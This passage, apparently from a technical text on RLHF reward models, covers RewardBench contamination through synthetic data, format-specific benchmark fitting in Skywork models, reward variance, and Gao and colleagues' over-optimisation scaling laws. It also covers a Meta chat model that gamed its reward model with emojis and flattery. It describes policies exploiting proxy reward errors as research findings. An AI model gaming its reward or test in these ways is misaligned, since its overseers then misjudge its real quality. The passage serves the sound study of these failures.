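Lambert, one of RewardBench's creators, published the evidence in *MagPie RewardBench Contamination (found through SkyWorks Preferences)*. His script flagged any training prompt that shared at least seven consecutive words with a benchmark prompt. It found matches for 673 of RewardBench's 2,985 prompts, about four in five of them mathematics or coding problems. Some matches seemed to be whole prompts, including a long request to play a version of "20 Questions" about the user's personality. Others may be coincidences or stock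 phrases, so the number of real copies is probably lower than 673.

Most of the matching training prompts came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. Its makers gave Llama 3.1 405B an empty chat template and let the model generate the user's question. Lambert suspects that Meta had trained Llama on some of these prompts and that the model reproduced them. A team can therefore import test prompts through a synthetic dataset without copying the benchmark.

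Liu and colleagues removed the matching Magpie Ultra pairs and retrained both of their models. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that there were 4,957 matching pairs.

| | Original data | Cleaned data |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged training prompts | 5,402 | 445 |
| RewardBench prompts with a match | 673 | 460 |
| RewardBench score, 8B model | 92.5% | 93.1% |
| RewardBench score, 27B model | 93.8% | 94.3% |

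The scores rose slightly, although removing leaked test material should normally lower them. One likely reason is that the overlap was in the prompts. Llama had written new answers to them and another reward model had labelled those answers, so the training data didn't show which of RewardBench's answers was the chosen one. Liu and colleagues suggest that the removed pairs reflected preferences that differed from the benchmark's. The comparison is imperfect because 460 benchmark prompts still had a match and the team used a validation set to decide when to stop the second round of training. The team also tried removing every matching pair and got almost the same result. The RewardBench leaderboard now flags models trained on the original data.

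The company's next series, Skywork-Reward-V2, is harder to check for test items because its training data are private. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for indirect evidence in 154 multiple-choice items from JudgeBench. Each prompt asks the model to repeat its answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted this instruction and the repeated letters, which should not affect which answer is correct. The accuracy of the flagship model, trained on 40 million comparisons, fell from 80.5% to 66.9%. Four other Skywork models lost between 4.6 and 5.9 points, and one of them now scored higher than the flagship, at 70.1%. The flagship's additional loss, compared with the other models, amounts to about a dozen items. This suggests that it had learned something specific to the benchmark's format, but doesn't prove that the test items were in its training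 data. Wang recommends keeping the data of some benchmarks private.

### Equal accuracy, unequal training signals

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. If one reward model scores Answer A above Answer B by 0.01 and another does so by 2, both get the pair right. In the earlier example, the reference model gave A 20% of the time and $\beta$, the weight of the penalty for drifting from that model, was 0.5. The best policy would then give A 20.3% of the time with the first reward model and 93% with the second.

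Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this difference with the reward variance, which is the variance of the rewards of the policy's own answers to a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-\bar r(x)\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $\bar r(x)$ is the average reward of those answers. For the two reward models, the variance is 0.2 × 0.8 times the squared gap, which gives 0.000016 and 0.64, respectively.

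Low variance slows reinforcement learning because the algorithm pushes an answer up or down in proportion to its probability and to how far its reward is from the average. In a simple policy with one adjustable number per answer, the push on Answer A is 0.0016 with the first reward model and 0.32 with the second. Developers can multiply all the rewards by a constant, but that doesn't help if a reward model gives widely different rewards to answers about keyboards and nearly equal rewards to answers about headset refunds.

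Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum ten times as long. They also prove, for the simple kind of policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slow while training with one that gets almost every pair wrong is fast. The inaccurate model only has to give one good answer a much higher reward than every other answer. Variance also depends on the policy. If a reward model distinguishes only between answers that a policy never writes, that policy can't learn from it, though another policy might.

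To test this, the team used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, in place of people's true preferences. They trained reward models on different mixtures of comparisons, in which the share of answers generated by the policy itself ranged from none to all. They also compressed ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. They then used each reward model to train a policy with 2.8 billion parameters.

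| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on other models' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half and half | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM, squeezed | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the squeezed version raised true quality, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than training on less accurate reward models did. For roughly the first two epochs, even training on ArmoRM itself worked less well than training on one of the trained reward models. With longer training, the quality of policies trained on imperfect rewards levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

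After one epoch, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on other models' answers. The negative correlation partly reflects the choice of reward models, which included one that the team had deliberately made accurate and slow. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. High variance alone isn't enough. Among four public reward models, the one with the highest variance had the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4. It produced the largest rise in its own reward but not in true quality.

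Meta's team now favours prompts on which the scores of several answers vary widely. It first looked for difficult prompts by picking those with the lowest average reward, but this selected four times too many role-play and romantic conversations because long conversations got lower scores. Scores can differ in this way when a reward model has no common zero point across prompts.

### What a benchmark score predicts

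In best-of-n selection, a reward model picks the answer it scores highest from several candidates. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task. Malik and colleagues tested 113 imperfect reward models. A small model, Tülu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, and each reward model picked one answer per prompt. Across the reward models, the average quality of the picks had a correlation of 0.87 with RewardBench 2 scores.

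The result was different for reinforcement learning, in which the team used 17 of the reward models to train the same small model with PPO. The starting model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks, and a version trained with DPO averaged 60.3. Policies trained with very weak reward models did badly, but those trained with reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all did about as well as the DPO version.

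Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely improved the policy. These had started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas the policy had started from Tülu 3, a different fine-tuned version of the same base model. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply a top model's training recipe to their own model instead of downloading the finished reward model. Other benchmarks had the same weakness as RewardBench 2. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top reward models, a higher score on the first RewardBench went with worse results after reinforcement learning.

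### Over-optimisation

A reward model that starts out good can become unreliable as training continues. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality of the answers falls. It is hard to measure with people because they would have to judge new answers at every stage of training.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. It labelled 100,000 comparisons of a policy's answers, and the team trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised the policy against a proxy, by best-of-n selection or PPO, and tracked the gold model's score. It first rose and then fell, and these formulas fit the results:

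$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d(\alpha-\beta\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

$R$ is the gain in the gold score, and $d$ measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method, and this $\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. The next table uses the invented values $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$.

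| Answers to choose from | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.99 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from 1,400, because the larger pool contains more answers that the proxy scores too highly. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula to results for up to 1,000 answers and correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

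Random error in the proxy can't fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, the real share of an increase in the proxy score is the gold variance divided by the total variance. If the noise variance is a third of the gold variance, 75% of each increase is real, so the gold score rises more slowly than the proxy score but never falls. A fall requires a systematic error, such as mistakenly giving high scores to ten-paragraph refusals.

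Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons raised the gold score, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A larger policy did not over-optimise more. A KL penalty had an effect similar to stopping training early and did not raise the gold score at a given distance from the initial policy, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings. The gold model was also perfectly consistent, unlike human labellers.

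Later researchers have questioned how general the curve is. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes analyses in which true quality rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers. The outcome depends on the kind of error in the proxy. A constant offset, for example, does no harm. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but did not find a law for its effect, and studies how the information in comparisons limits the quality a policy can reach. It also cites work that found the same rise and fall in DPO.

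The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that collecting new comparisons and retraining the reward model slows over-optimisation, but the benefit shrinks with each round. It also describes generative reward models that did better on validation data when they reasoned before scoring, but this advantage shrank and often reversed in policy training.

### A second scorer trained on the same preferences

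Meta's team checks each new version of its chat model with two reward models. Both started from Llama 3.1 70B and learned from the same comparisons. The one that the team calls pointwise scores a single answer and trains with the Bradley–Terry loss, so despite its name it doesn't learn from ratings. The pairwise one reads both answers together and outputs one number, $s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)$, with the loss

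$$L_{\text{pairwise}}=-t\log\sigma\big(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1)\big)-(1-t)\log\big(1-\sigma(s_\theta(x,y_0,y_1))\big)$$

where $t$ is 1 if the annotator preferred $y_0$ and 0 otherwise. Only the pointwise scores guide reinforcement learning. For evaluation, the team calculates how often each reward model favours the new version's answer over the old one's.

The pairwise model can expose errors that come from scoring answers one at a time. If the policy starts using a phrase that the pointwise model overrates, the pairwise model may not overrate it too. But if annotators usually preferred flattering answers, both models will have learned to reward flattery. Suppose each model is wrong on 10% of pairs. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 1% of pairs. But if 80% of each model's errors come from the shared labels, both are wrong on about 8%, and the pairwise model catches few of the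 pointwise model's mistakes.

Version 12, the team's clearest failure, fits this concern. Its reward-model win rate of 70.7% on user traffic suggested a large improvement over the previous version. But in a week-long test with real users, breadth of engagement hardly changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%. The warning sign before launch was a second win rate of only 43.7%, on internal traffic. Nie and colleagues describe the two win rates in one place as results on different prompts and in another as results from reward models trained on different data. On either reading, the disagreement came from a different source of conversations, and they don't attribute it to pointwise versus pairwise scoring.

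The team now treats a large gap between the two sources as a warning and tries to keep win rates below 65%, ideally near 60%. The next three versions did better, but that alone doesn't show that 65% is the right limit. The limit is based mainly on one failure, and the team also changed its annotation guidelines and data after version 12 because the model was using too many emojis.

The shop could get a more independent check by training a second reward model on other labellers' comparisons of recent answers and having people compare a sample of the answers before launch. Some changes in a policy's answers don't come from the reward model. When Meta's team removed every emoji from the answers before scoring them, the average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per answer over 120 training steps, because the policy copied the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A second reward model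 that also ignored emojis would have missed this increase, but counting the emojis revealed it.
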